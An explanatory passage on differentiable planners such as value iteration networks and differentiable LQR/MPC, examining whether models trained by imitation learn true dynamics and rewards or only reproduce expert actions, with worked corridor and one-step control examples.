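# Differentiable planners inside policy networks: do they learn how the world works or only imitate experts?

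## Planning, control and learning from experts

A differentiable planner is a planning algorithm that sits inside a neural network and changes as the network trains. Like any planner, it needs a dynamics model, which predicts how the world responds to an action, and a reward, which scores the outcomes. (Engineers often use a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign flipped.) A person supplies both in an ordinary planner, but a differentiable planner can learn them during training, because calculus can trace an error in its output back through the planning computation to the numbers in the model and the reward that need to change.

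The best-known design is the value iteration network, or VIN. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) gave a network the agent's position and a picture of a grid with obstacles and a goal, and a planner inside the network computed a route. The network was trained only to match the move that an expert, an optimal route-finder, would make from the same square. On new maps of 28 by 28 squares, it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle 97% of the time.

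This network was not given the effects of its moves, such as "up" shifting the agent one square up. Its planner needed a table of these effects, so the network learned one during training. That table may describe the grid, or it may just hold whatever numbers make the planner agree with the expert. Tamar and colleagues wrote that the planner's components are "not necessarily the true rewards and transitions". The difference matters in practice because only a table that describes the grid could be reused for other tasks on the same grid, or read by a person to see where the network will go wrong.

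### States, actions and values

The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making one decision after another. At each step, the agent, which chooses the actions, is in a state, which on the grid is the square it occupies. It then takes an action, such as a move up. The dynamics give the probability P(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s', and the reward R(s,a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state or gives each action a probability.

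The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives an example: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent prefers the shorter route. Under the best possible behaviour, values satisfy the Bellman equation:

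V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

V(s) is the value of state s, and "max over a" picks the best available action. The bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The sum Σ covers every possible next state s', each weighted by its probability.

Value iteration turns the equation into a procedure. It starts from any guess at V, works out the right-hand side for every state, takes the results as the new guess, and repeats. Each sweep shrinks the largest remaining error at least by the factor γ. (A VIN carries out these sweeps as layers of a neural network.)

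Murphy uses a column of five cells with two actions, up and down. The episode ends when the agent enters either end cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and all values starting at zero, the first sweep gives the cell just above the bottom a value of 1. The second gives the middle cell 0.9, the third gives the cell above it 0.81, and later sweeps change nothing. The best policy is to move down from every cell.

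The policy depends jointly on the reward and the dynamics. In the middle cell, the planner chooses "down" because the model predicts that this moves the agent nearer the reward, but someone who saw only the choice could not tell how much the reward and the dynamics each contributed.

### Planning for machines that move continuously

A robot arm's state is a list of positions and speeds rather than a square on a grid, and its actions are forces. Control theorists call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they minimise cost, whereas reinforcement learning researchers maximise reward.

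The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) finds an exact solution when each component of the next state is a weighted sum of the components of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic, for example the squared distance from a target plus the squared effort. Real machines rarely meet these conditions, so iterative LQR (iLQR) starts from a trial trajectory, approximates the dynamics near it as linear and the cost as quadratic, solves the approximate problem, and repeats from the improved trajectory.

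Model predictive control (MPC) runs a solver of this kind while the machine operates. The controller plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first, observes the new state and plans again. Replanning corrects many errors but not all. In one of Murphy's examples, going down first earns 20 for certain. Going up first leads at random to one of two states, each of which pays 30 for the right second move and nothing for the wrong one. A planner that must fix both moves in advance values "up" at 15 and goes down. If it accounted for observing the state before choosing the second move, it would go up and collect 30.

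Weaknesses in the planner matter to the main question because training can adjust the cost function to compensate for them. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) cites earlier work by Tamar and others in which a learned term added to the cost function let a controller with a short planning horizon approximate one with a longer horizon. Because that term compensates for the short horizon, it would be misleading to read it as a description of the controller's goal.

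### Four ways of learning, by the data they use

System identification fits a dynamics model to transitions, training it to predict the next state from the current state and action. It doesn't require an expert or use rewards.

Imitation learning uses the actions an expert took in the states the expert visited. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the problem as classification, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct label. Murphy points out that the loss doesn't account for the fact that each action determines the next state, so a policy with small errors on the expert's states can drift into states where its errors are large. On the largest maps in the grid experiment, for example, one conventional network without a planner predicted the expert's individual moves with a lower error than the VIN (0.09 against 0.11), yet it reached the goal only 76.6% of the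 time.

Reinforcement learning has no expert. The agent acts, observes the rewards and next states that follow, and adjusts its policy to earn more.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns from an expert's actions, as imitation learning does, but it outputs a reward that explains them. Ordinary planning or reinforcement learning can then use that reward to produce a policy. Murphy notes that infinitely many rewards make any given expert optimal, so every IRL method needs a further principle for choosing among them. Classical IRL also requires the dynamics in advance. Tamar and colleagues distinguish their own networks from IRL on this point, because their networks can learn the transitions too.

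*General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper, relates its own result to planning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Planning derives a policy from a dynamics model and a goal. IRL derives a goal from a policy and a dynamics model. The paper's result derives a dynamics model from a policy and a goal.

A differentiable planner trained by imitation may have to learn both the reward and the dynamics from samples of the expert's policy alone. This raises the question of identifiability, or whether any amount of such data could determine either one. Designers can make the problem easier by supplying one of the two. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* tests learners that fit the dynamics with the cost given, the cost with the dynamics given, or both, using only the expert's actions. When the dynamics are fixed, or stay crude while the reward adapts,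 the network is in effect doing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Learning accurate dynamics would go further, since classical IRL assumes they are given.

### Three things the planner might contain

The planner may contain a model that predicts the real system. In the corridor, "up" in its table would move the agent up, "down" would move it down, and the reward would be at the bottom.

A model can also make wrong predictions and still lead to the right decisions. Suppose that in the table, "up" leaves the agent where it is. That is false, but all the values stay the same, and "down" is still best everywhere. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise. It starts with a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state. For a policy and a function v, the Bellman update is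 the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same update for every policy and function in these sets. The table with the wrong "up" is value equivalent to the true model for the policy "always go down", whichever functions are chosen.

Such a model can be useful when capacity is limited. Murphy explains that a small network that must predict camera images may use its capacity on the background and miss the small moving object that matters for control. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best-fitting predictive model in a limited class can fail to be value equivalent even when the class contains a model that is. According to the follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models learned on this principle can outperform conventionally learned ones of the same capacity.

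Grimm and colleagues count VINs among the successes that their value equivalence principle explains. Applying that explanation to a VIN that learns from an expert needs some care, because an imitation loss is a weaker constraint than value equivalence. It only requires the planner's final choice to match the expert's, so any values that produce that choice are acceptable.

That allows the third possibility, a "model" that is only a means of reproducing expert actions. Suppose the table reverses every move, so that "down" carries the agent up, and the reward is at the top. The planner now chooses "down" in every cell, as the expert does. Its dynamics, reward and values are all wrong, but the errors cancel. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses the term "action model" for a policy seen as a predictor of actions, and here the whole network would be an action model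 structured like a planner.

### Observations that would tell them apart

All three corridor planners imitate the expert perfectly, so distinguishing them requires measurements other than the imitation loss. In the table below, "new goal" means that an engineer moves the reward to the top cell by hand. "Changed dynamics" means that the real controls swap while the real goal stays at the bottom. In that case, the planner receives the correct new table of moves but keeps the reward it learned.

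| What the planner holds | Predicted next states | New goal | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| True moves, reward at the bottom | Right for both actions | Goes up, correctly | Chooses "up", correctly |
| "Up" does nothing, reward at the bottom | Right for "down", wrong for "up" | Finds no route | Chooses "up", correctly |
| Moves reversed, reward at the top | Wrong for both actions | Chooses "down", wrongly | Chooses "down", wrongly |

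Prediction error is informative only if the test includes actions that the expert avoids. The planner with the useless "up" would score perfectly on the expert's own data, because the expert never goes up. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) reports the same problem in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. One version of the model learned to predict next states from demonstrations alone, and a second also learned from simulated departures from the expert's actions. The two predicted about equally well under the expert's recorded actions. Under random actions, the first version's error for the block's position was 0.025 on a normalised scale, slightly worse than the 0.023 from assuming that no action had taken place. The second version's error was 0.007. When a planner searched with the first version, the block covered 43.8% of the target on average, compared with 72.1% when the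 same network followed its imitation policy without planning. Planning with the second version raised coverage to 78.4%. A planner trained only with an imitation loss lacks the next-state training that Pandya's models had, so there is little reason to expect it to predict better on actions outside the demonstrations.

A lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* reports an experiment in which the expert's pendulum had damping and a wind-like force that the learner's equations could not express. System identification produced a model that predicted next states slightly better, but training on the imitation loss produced one that matched the expert's actions better. This is evidence against the first possibility for this network, but it does not decide between the other two, because the experiment scored actions only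 by how well they matched the expert's.

New goals constrain the learned model more because each one tends to bring a new best policy and new values. Grimm and colleagues show that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the requirement covers more policies and functions. With |S| states, |A| actions and a known reward, m suitably independent policies and k independent functions leave at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions of freedom in the dynamics. For the corridor, one policy and a full set of five functions give a bound of 25, and adding a second policy that takes the other action everywhere reduces it to zero. *General agents contain world models* shows a related result, that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model, which an algorithm can extract from the agent's policy.

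By this standard, the grid experiment was a harder test than the corridor because the goal varied from map to map and the expert moved in every direction. A more demanding test would set a different kind of goal, such as visiting two places in order. The engineer would have to supply the reward directly, because otherwise a failure might only show that the network cannot read an unfamiliar picture of the goal.

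A changed-dynamics test is useful when it gives the planner the new dynamics and checks whether the learned reward still makes sense with them. Without the new dynamics, even a perfect model of the old world will fail. The VIN's learned reward might not make sense with new dynamics, because its table of moves is the same for every square of the grid and can't represent a wall that blocks movement in one place. The network instead learned to give obstacles a strongly negative reward. Its plans avoid walls, but what it has learned about walls is in the reward and would stay there if the table of moves were corrected.

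## How value iteration networks work

Planning on a grid and recognising objects in a picture can use the same arithmetic. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, slides a small window of weights, called a kernel, across the picture and computes a weighted sum of the numbers under it at each position. Value iteration likewise adds up the values of the cells that a move might lead to, each weighted by the probability of landing there. Tamar and colleagues used this similarity to write value iteration as layers of a neural network, so standard software can train the planner together with the layers around it.

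### From a map to a move

In the grid experiment, the input consists of the agent's position and two maps, one with a 1 at every obstacle and the other with a 1 at the goal. The network computes a move in five steps:

1. Two convolutional layers turn the maps into a reward map, with one number per cell.
2. Another convolution computes Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in cell s and choosing well afterwards. Its output has one map, or channel, per action. Each channel has its own kernels, which cover a cell and its eight neighbours.
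3. The highest number across the channels becomes the cell's new value.
4. The new values go back into step 2 along with the unchanged reward map. Steps 2 and 3 run K times in total, with the same kernels each time.
5. The network picks out the Q-values at the agent's position, and a final layer converts them into a probability for each of the eight possible moves.

Written out, steps 2 and 3 are:

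Q(s,a) = Σ [ W_a(d) r(s+d) + U_a(d) V(s+d) ]

V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

The sum runs over nine offsets d, one for the cell itself and one for each neighbour. The reward map is r, the current values are V, and W_a and U_a are the learned kernels of channel a. U_a takes the place of the discounted transition probabilities γP(s'|s,a) in the Bellman equation, so it serves as the network's transition model.

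During training, the software compares the output probabilities with the expert's move and sends the error back through all K repetitions, a method called unrolling. The repetitions share their kernels, so the corrections from all of them add up in the same few weights. With the ten channels that Tamar and colleagues used, the planner has only 180 weights (10 channels × 9 offsets × 2 input maps). The two layers that produce the reward map have about 4,000, so most of what the network can learn about a map has to go into the reward.

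The 180 weights are also less constrained than a real table of moves. They don't have to be probabilities, or even positive. Ishida (2024) points out in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* that separate kernels for rewards and values allow the two to spread across the map by different rules, which no real dynamics would permit. The network has more channels than moves, because Tamar and colleagues found that extra channels improved learning, and no channel has to stand for a particular move such as "north". Swapping two channels, along with their weights in the final layer, would leave the network's behavior unchanged, so anyone comparing the kernels with the real moves first has to work out which channel goes with which move.

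### Value spreads one cell at a time

Suppose an agent can move left or right along a corridor of five cells, with the goal in cell 5. The reward map has a 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each kernel needs only three weights, for the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. The correct value kernel for "right" is (0, 0, 0.9), because the move always leads to the right neighbour, whose value is multiplied by the discount factor. The value kernel for "left" is (0.9, 0, 0). Both reward kernels are (0, 1, 0), which picks out the reward in the agent's own cell.

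All values start at zero, so the first iteration only copies the reward map. In the second iteration, the "right" channel gives cell 4 a score of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the "left" channel gives it 0, so its value becomes 0.9. If the episode ends at the goal, so that cell 5 keeps its value of 1, the calculation continues like this:

| Iteration | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
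| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value first reaches cell 1 at the fifth iteration. With K = 4, both channels would still be zero there, so the network would have no basis for choosing a direction. A reward kernel that looked one cell ahead would save one iteration. Tamar and colleagues state that a goal L steps away needs at least L iterations. They set K to 10 for maps of 8 by 8 squares, 20 for 16 by 16 and 36 for 28 by 28, so that the goal could influence every cell.

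A VIN would not produce exactly this table, because the episode ends only in cell 5 but the network uses the same kernels in every cell. It therefore also evaluates "left" in cell 5, as though the agent could step back and collect the reward again. After five iterations, its values would be 0.66, 0.73, 1.47, 1.63 and 2.47. Three of these are wrong, but all five still rise towards the goal, so the agent walks the right way.

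### One kernel for every cell

The same restriction is more serious when the map contains walls. Suppose cell 3 of the corridor is a wall. An agent in cell 2 that tries to move right stays in cell 2, so the correct kernel for "right" there would be (0, 0.9, 0). In cell 4, where nothing blocks the way, the correct kernel is still (0, 0, 0.9). A VIN has only one kernel for "right", so it cannot represent both.

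The true transition table P(s'|s,a) depends on s, the cell where the move starts, but U_a depends only on the offset from s to s'. More training data cannot remove this difference, so on any map with obstacles, the transitions inside a VIN cannot equal the true ones. At best, they describe how the agent moves on open ground.

This is why the VIN learns to penalise obstacles, as Ishida explains. The planner's model lets the agent walk into cell 3, so the penalty has to be large enough to keep it out. Suppose the reward in cell 3 is −0.5 and cell 5 keeps its value of 1. Cell 3 is then worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.31. This is still positive, so the planner sends an agent in cell 2 into the wall. With a reward of −2, cell 3 is worth −1.19 and the agent stays away.

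If the penalty is large enough, the values of the open cells can all be correct even though the transitions are false. The shared kernel therefore prevents a VIN from learning an accurate predictive model, but the VIN can still learn one that leads to the right decisions. In practice, the penalties are often too small. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (Ishida and Henriques, 2021) trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of states, it scored at least one collision as high as or higher than a legal move.

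In *Value Propagation Networks*, Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) explain why penalties fail on larger maps in particular. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and crossing a wall carries a penalty of 50. The planner goes around the wall as long as the detour adds fewer than 50 steps. On a bigger map where the detour adds 60 steps, going through the wall has the lower total penalty. Training on small maps doesn't push the network to learn a larger wall penalty, because 50 already reproduces every expert move. A network with correct transitions would not plan a path through the wall, however long the detour.

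The restriction is a design choice, and differentiable planners do not require it. Tamar and colleagues define VINs generally enough that the transitions can depend on the observed map. In their grid experiments they used fixed kernels, and they remarked that the network still planned successfully.

### What the original networks achieved

Tamar and colleagues trained the grid networks on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths on each. On new 8 by 8 maps, the VIN succeeded 99.6% of the time. On new 28 by 28 maps, it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a conventional five-layer convolutional network. Both networks learned from the same expert moves, so the gap is good evidence that the built-in planning computation helps the network handle new maps, but it is little evidence about whether the numbers inside the planner are correct.

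The learned reward map is more informative. Besides the penalties at obstacles, it has a large positive reward at the goal and a slightly negative one everywhere else. The values computed from it are highest at the goal and rise towards it along routes around the obstacles. Apart from the obstacle penalties, this is the standard way to set up a shortest-path problem, with a small penalty for each step and a reward at the goal. Nobody specified which squares to penalise, so the network must have learned this from the expert's detours.

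A test on photographs of Mars made the reward map harder to learn. The input was a greyscale image of terrain from above, 128 pixels on each side, which the planner divided into a grid of 16 by 16 squares. A square counted as an obstacle if it contained a slope of 10 degrees or more. The expert planned with elevation data, but the network received only the photograph and the expert's moves. It succeeded on 84.8% of test routes. Tamar and colleagues also trained a classifier on the true obstacle labels and gave its output to an ordinary planner, which succeeded on 90.3%. The network therefore learned most of the ability to recognise steep ground from expert moves alone, through gradients passed back through the planner. The terrain could affect the plan only through the reward map, so the network succeeded in learning a reward.

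The smallest gains came from WebNav, a test in which the agent reads four sentences from a target web page and has to reach that page by clicking links from another. For the full English Wikipedia, Tamar and colleagues planned on the link structure of a much smaller site, *Wikipedia for Schools*, and added the planner's output to that of an existing network. The combined network's first-choice link was wrong 50.6% of the time, against 52.0% for the existing network alone. It found the shortest route in about 30% of trials, against 28%. The right link was missing from its top four guesses 26.1% of the time, slightly worse than the existing network's 24.4%. The planner's transitions came from the smaller site's links and stayed fixed, so these results can't show whether the network can learn dynamics.

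### Transitions that vary from place to place

Later designs relaxed the shared kernel in different ways. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Value Iteration Networks*, wanted to plan on road networks, where junctions have different numbers of exits and a 3 by 3 window makes no sense. Their network, GVIN, treats the world as a graph, a set of points with connections between them. The weight with which value flows from point j back to point i is

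P(i,j) = A(i,j) × K(x_j − x_i)

Here x_i and x_j are the positions of the points on a plane. K is a learned function of the direction and distance between them, and it is the same everywhere, like a VIN's kernel. A(i,j) is zero if the points have no connection, so no value flows between them regardless of K. A GVIN can therefore represent a blocked move, but it does not have to discover which moves are blocked, because the connections are part of the input. On irregular graphs, the reward map is just the goal marker, with no learned layers, so all the learning takes place in K.

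On 16 by 16 grid mazes, the best GVIN succeeded 99.91% of the time and a VIN 99.30%. On irregular graphs with 100 points, the figures were 97.34% and 10.29%, but the VIN's input was a crude picture of the graph, produced by a conversion that Niu and colleagues themselves call naive.

They also trained one GVIN to imitate an expert on graphs of 100 points and another on graphs of 10 points, then tested both on 100 points. The two matched the expert's moves about equally often (58.9% and 56.1%), but the network trained on small graphs reached the goal only 6.73% of the time. When the same design learned on 10-point graphs by trial and error instead, it reached the goal every time. It also succeeded on all of its test trips across the highways of Minnesota and the streets of New York, which have 2,642 and 5,069 junctions. The design could evidently hold weights that work on much larger graphs,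 but imitation on small graphs did not produce them, and the rate of agreement with the expert barely reflected this failure.

Nardelli and colleagues kept the grid but made the transitions depend on the map. In their Value Propagation network (VProp), a convolutional network takes the map as input and assigns each cell a number p between 0 and 1, which controls how much value passes through the cell. p is near 1 for open ground and near 0 for walls. The same network also assigns each cell a reward for entering it and a penalty for leaving it.

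This introduced an ambiguity. VProp can represent a wall either by a low p or by a high cost, and on maps of limited size both work equally well. Only the first carries over to larger maps, for the reason given above. Nardelli and colleagues removed the choice in a second version, MVProp, which can spread only positive rewards:

V(s) ← max( V(s), max over neighbours s' of [ r(s) + p(s)(V(s') − r(s)) ] )

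In the corridor with a wall in cell 3, let p be 0.9 in the open cells and 0 in the wall. Cell 5 has the value 1 and cell 4 gets 0.9. Cell 3 gets 0 × 0.9 = 0, so cells 1 and 2 stay at 0, which is correct because the agent can't reach the goal from there. The model lets the agent enter the wall, a cell with value 0, whereas under the true rule a blocked agent stays where it is. When the goal is the only reward, both rules give the open cells the same values.

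Nardelli and colleagues trained all their networks by trial and error, so their scores are not comparable with VIN's imitation results. On 16 by 16 maps from the original VIN data, the win rates were 63.6% for VIN, 94.4% for VProp and 100% for MVProp. On 64 by 64 maps, they were 4.0%, 53.2% and 100%. MVProp's success is partly due to a built-in assumption that every action leads with certainty to one particular neighbouring cell, which leaves it to learn only where value can pass and where the goal is.

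### Planning further ahead

Longer routes need more iterations, and each iteration adds a layer to the network. Tamar and colleagues tried to reduce the number of iterations with a hierarchical version, which first plans on a map at half the resolution. It then enlarges the values and feeds them to the detailed planner as an additional reward. On 28 by 28 maps, this version needed 16 iterations at each level, compared with 36 for the standard network, and its success rate was 98.1% rather than 97%.

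The coarse values are a form of reward shaping, a change to the reward that makes planning easier. Tamar and colleagues suggest that even the plain VIN learns some shaping, because training adjusts the reward map to produce good moves within K iterations. Part of the learned reward may then only compensate for the planner stopping early, like the cost term that makes up for a controller's short horizon.

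Training is costly as well. Unrolling requires the computer to store the values from every iteration until the gradients have passed back through them. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, avoided this by computing gradients from the final values alone. Once value iteration has converged, another iteration changes nothing, so the values satisfy V = f(V, θ), where f is one iteration and θ stands for the learned weights. Differentiating both sides gives

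dV/dθ = (∂f/∂V)(dV/dθ) + ∂f/∂θ

This is a linear equation for the unknown dV/dθ, and everything else in it depends only on the final V.

For example, in the corridor without a wall, V(4) = γV(5), V(3) = γV(4) and so on, with V(5) fixed at 1. Differentiating these equations with respect to the discount factor γ shows how each value responds to it. At γ = 0.9, the slope for cell 4 is V(5) = 1. For cell 3 it is V(4) + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, for cell 2 it is V(3) + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.43, and for cell 1 it is V(2) + 0.9 × 2.43 = 2.92. This calculation did not use the table of earlier iterations, and its result for cell 1 matches the slope found directly from V(1) = γ⁴, which is 4γ³ = 2.92.

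In a network, the computer also solves this equation by repetition. Zhao and colleagues found that about 15 repetitions were enough for maps from 15 by 15 to 49 by 49 squares, however many iterations the planner had used. The method needs a planner that has nearly converged, and it did worse than unrolling when the planner ran for only about 10 iterations.

It did not improve the plain VIN. In a task where a two-jointed robot arm had to avoid obstacles, with the two joint angles forming an 18 by 18 grid, average success fell from 89.7% to 80.5%. On a finer 36 by 36 grid, it fell from 74.8% to 56.3%. More elaborate variants of VIN did improve. The average for SymVIN, whose kernels treat rotated and mirrored maps alike, rose from 55.2% to 99.6% on the 18 by 18 grid. Much of that increase came from more stable training, because some of the unrolled SymVIN's training runs had failed altogether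 and lowered its average.

In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept unrolling value iteration and got it to work in very deep networks. They attributed VIN's difficulty with long routes to its shared kernel as well as to insufficient depth. In their network, DT-VIN, a convolutional layer computes a separate set of kernels for each cell from the 3 by 3 patch of the maze around it. For four actions, this takes 324 weights instead of 36. The network also constrains the weights in each kernel to be positive and add up to 1, like probabilities. Without that constraint, the gradients grew until training broke down.

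To train thousands of layers, Wang and colleagues also compared the expert's move with the output of intermediate layers. If the shortest path has l steps, layer l and every later layer should give the right answer, so the training loss includes every tenth layer from layer l on. This loss requires the length of the expert's path as well as its moves.

They tested DT-VIN on mazes against VIN and Highway VIN, an earlier design by some of the same researchers. Highway VIN uses shortcuts between layers to train networks up to 300 layers deep. The table shows how often each network reached the goal at its best-performing depth.

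| Maze and length of shortest path | VIN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 35, up to 100 steps | 68.4% | 90.7% | 100.0% |
| 35 × 35, 200 to 300 steps | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 × 100, up to 600 steps | 45.1% | 69.1% | 100.0% |
| 100 × 100, 1,200 to 1,800 steps | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

VIN's scores are much lower here than in the original experiment because these mazes have long winding routes, whereas Tamar and colleagues scattered obstacles over open ground. Adding layers alone did not help VIN. On the 100 by 100 mazes, Wang and colleagues found that both older designs did better with 600 layers than with 5,000, the number DT-VIN used.

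Wang and colleagues also gave a 600-layer DT-VIN the old shared kernel, and its success rate dropped sharply. That result supports their diagnosis, but it somewhat overstates the kernel's importance because, as they note, the extra losses at intermediate layers themselves harm a network with a shared kernel. For 35 by 35 mazes at 600 layers, training DT-VIN took 53.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4.2 for VIN.

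DT-VIN can represent a wall as a move that leads nowhere, which VIN cannot. But its reward map also comes from a learned layer that takes the walls as input, so it can still penalise walls as VIN does, or combine the two methods. Nardelli and colleagues found the same ambiguity in VProp. MVProp has a restriction that removes it, but DT-VIN has no equivalent.

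## How differentiable LQR and model predictive control work

A value iteration network stores one value for every square of its map. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so a grid with only ten divisions for each would need 10¹⁴ cells. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) avoids the grid by assuming linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The lowest remaining cost from any state is then a quadratic function of that state, so a small set of coefficients per time step describes it for every state.

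*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) showed how to train such a planner efficiently. Its main result is that the gradient of a loss with respect to the costs and dynamics comes from solving one more LQR problem, in which the gradient of the loss replaces the linear cost.

### The problem and its optimality conditions

The planner chooses states and actions for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Let τₜ be a column of numbers that lists the state xₜ and then the action uₜ. The planner minimises

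Σ [ ½ τₜᵀCₜτₜ + cₜᵀτₜ ]

subject to the dynamics

xₜ₊₁ = Fₜτₜ + fₜ

from a known first state. (The sign ᵀ turns a column into a row, so cₜᵀτₜ is a weighted sum.) The matrix Cₜ holds the quadratic costs, such as a penalty on squared effort, and the vector cₜ holds linear costs, which can move the target away from zero. Fₜ and fₜ make up the dynamics model. Fₜ multiplies the current state and action, and fₜ adds a constant influence such as gravity. Training can change all four.

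The usual way to handle the dynamics is to add them to the cost, each with a multiplier λₜ. The result is the Lagrangian:

L = Σ [ ½ τₜᵀCₜτₜ + cₜᵀτₜ + λₜᵀ(Fₜτₜ + fₜ − xₜ₊₁) ]

At the best plan, the slope of L with respect to every state, action and multiplier is zero. Mathematicians call these equations the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

Cₜτₜ + cₜ + Fₜᵀλₜ = (λₜ₋₁, 0)

Fₜτₜ + fₜ = xₜ₊₁

In the first line, the entries for the state equal λₜ₋₁ and the entries for the action equal zero. The last step has no successor, so its λₜ term drops out. Each λₜ measures how fast the remaining cost rises as the next state xₜ₊₁ increases. The action entries therefore mean that, as the action increases, the current step's cost rises exactly as fast as the remaining cost falls.

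These equations are linear in the unknowns, so together they form one large linear system, Kw + q = 0. Here w lists every state, action and multiplier, K contains the matrices C and F, and q contains c, f and the first state. Solvers go through this system one time step at a time. They start at the last step and work backwards, as value iteration does, computing the remaining cost as a function of the state. Then they work forwards from the first state to compute the actions. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the horizon.

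### The gradient as a second LQR problem

Let ℓ be the training loss, for example the squared difference between the planned actions and the expert's. If a parameter θ changes slightly, the plan has to shift so that the KKT conditions still hold. Write r for the left-hand side, Kw + q. Differentiating r = 0 gives

K (dw/dθ) = −∂r/∂θ

This is implicit differentiation, the method that the previous section applied to value iteration. Solving the equation separately for every parameter would be slow. But the loss depends on the plan through a single gradient, ∇ℓ, and K is symmetric, so it is enough to solve

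K δ = −(∇ℓ, 0)

once and then compute dℓ/dθ = δᵀ(∂r/∂θ) for each parameter. K is the same matrix as before, and only the right-hand side has changed. The vector δ therefore satisfies the optimality conditions of another LQR problem: minimise

Σ [ ½ δτₜᵀCₜδτₜ + ∇ℓₜᵀδτₜ ]

subject to δxₜ₊₁ = Fₜδτₜ, starting from δx₁ = 0. The linear cost c has become ∇ℓ, and the constant f has become zero. The solution consists of a trajectory δτₜ and its multipliers δλₜ, and these give all the gradients:

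| Parameter | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|
| Linear cost cₜ | δτₜ |
| Quadratic cost Cₜ | ½(δτₜτₜᵀ + τₜδτₜᵀ) |
| Constant in the dynamics fₜ | δλₜ |
| Dynamics matrix Fₜ | δλₜτₜᵀ + λₜδτₜᵀ |

None of these formulas contains an observed next state. The trajectory τₜ is the plan computed from the learned model, and the expert's data enter only through ∇ℓ. If the loss compares only actions, a wrong prediction produces a training signal only when it leads to a wrong action.

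Solving once saves considerable time when there are many parameters. In *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) found that, for a chain of masses with 113 parameters, computing the gradient of one loss was about four times faster than computing how the plan changes with each parameter.

### A worked example with one step

Suppose a controller starts in state x, chooses one action u, and ends in state y = ax + bu. The cost is u² + y². The parameter a describes how the state changes without any action, and b describes how strongly the action affects the state.

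The direct calculation substitutes the dynamics into the cost, which gives u² + (ax + bu)². Setting its slope to zero gives 2u + 2b(ax + bu) = 0, so the best action is

u = −abx / (1 + b²)

and its derivatives are

du/da = −bx / (1 + b²)

du/db = −ax(1 − b²) / (1 + b²)²

The KKT route should give the same answer. The Lagrangian is u² + y² + λ(ax + bu − y), and its three conditions are

2u + bλ = 0

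2y − λ = 0

ax + bu − y = 0

They give the same u as before, with y = ax/(1 + b²) and λ = 2y. To find the derivative of the action itself, take ℓ = u, so that ∇ℓ is 1 for the action and 0 for the state. The second LQR problem is to minimise δu² + δy² + δu subject to δy = bδu. Its solution is

δu = −1 / (2(1 + b²))

δλ = −b / (1 + b²)

The last row of the table gives δλ·x as the gradient for a, because a multiplies x and the first state is fixed. This equals −bx/(1 + b²), as before. The gradient for b is δλ·u + λ·δu. Substituting the values gives (ab²x − ax)/(1 + b²)², which also matches the direct calculation.

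At a = b = 1 and x = 2, the best action is −1, λ = 2, δu = −¼ and δλ = −½. The derivative with respect to a is −1, and the derivative with respect to b is ½ − ½ = 0. A higher b makes each unit of effort move the state further, which favours pushing harder but also means that less effort is needed. These two effects cancel at b = 1.

A small error in b therefore leaves the action unchanged to first order. If the model has b = 1.1 instead of 1, the action moves from −1 to −0.995, although the predicted result of taking action −1 falls from 1 to 0.9. The same error in a would change the action to −1.1.

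The zero derivative can also mislead training. Suppose the true parameters are a = 1 and b = 2, so the expert chooses −0.8, and the learner starts with a = b = 1. The learner's action differs from the expert's, but the gradient for b is zero, so gradient descent changes only a, which was already correct. Training stops at a = 0.8, where the learner matches the expert in every state even though both its parameters are wrong.

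### Nonlinear dynamics and missing curvature

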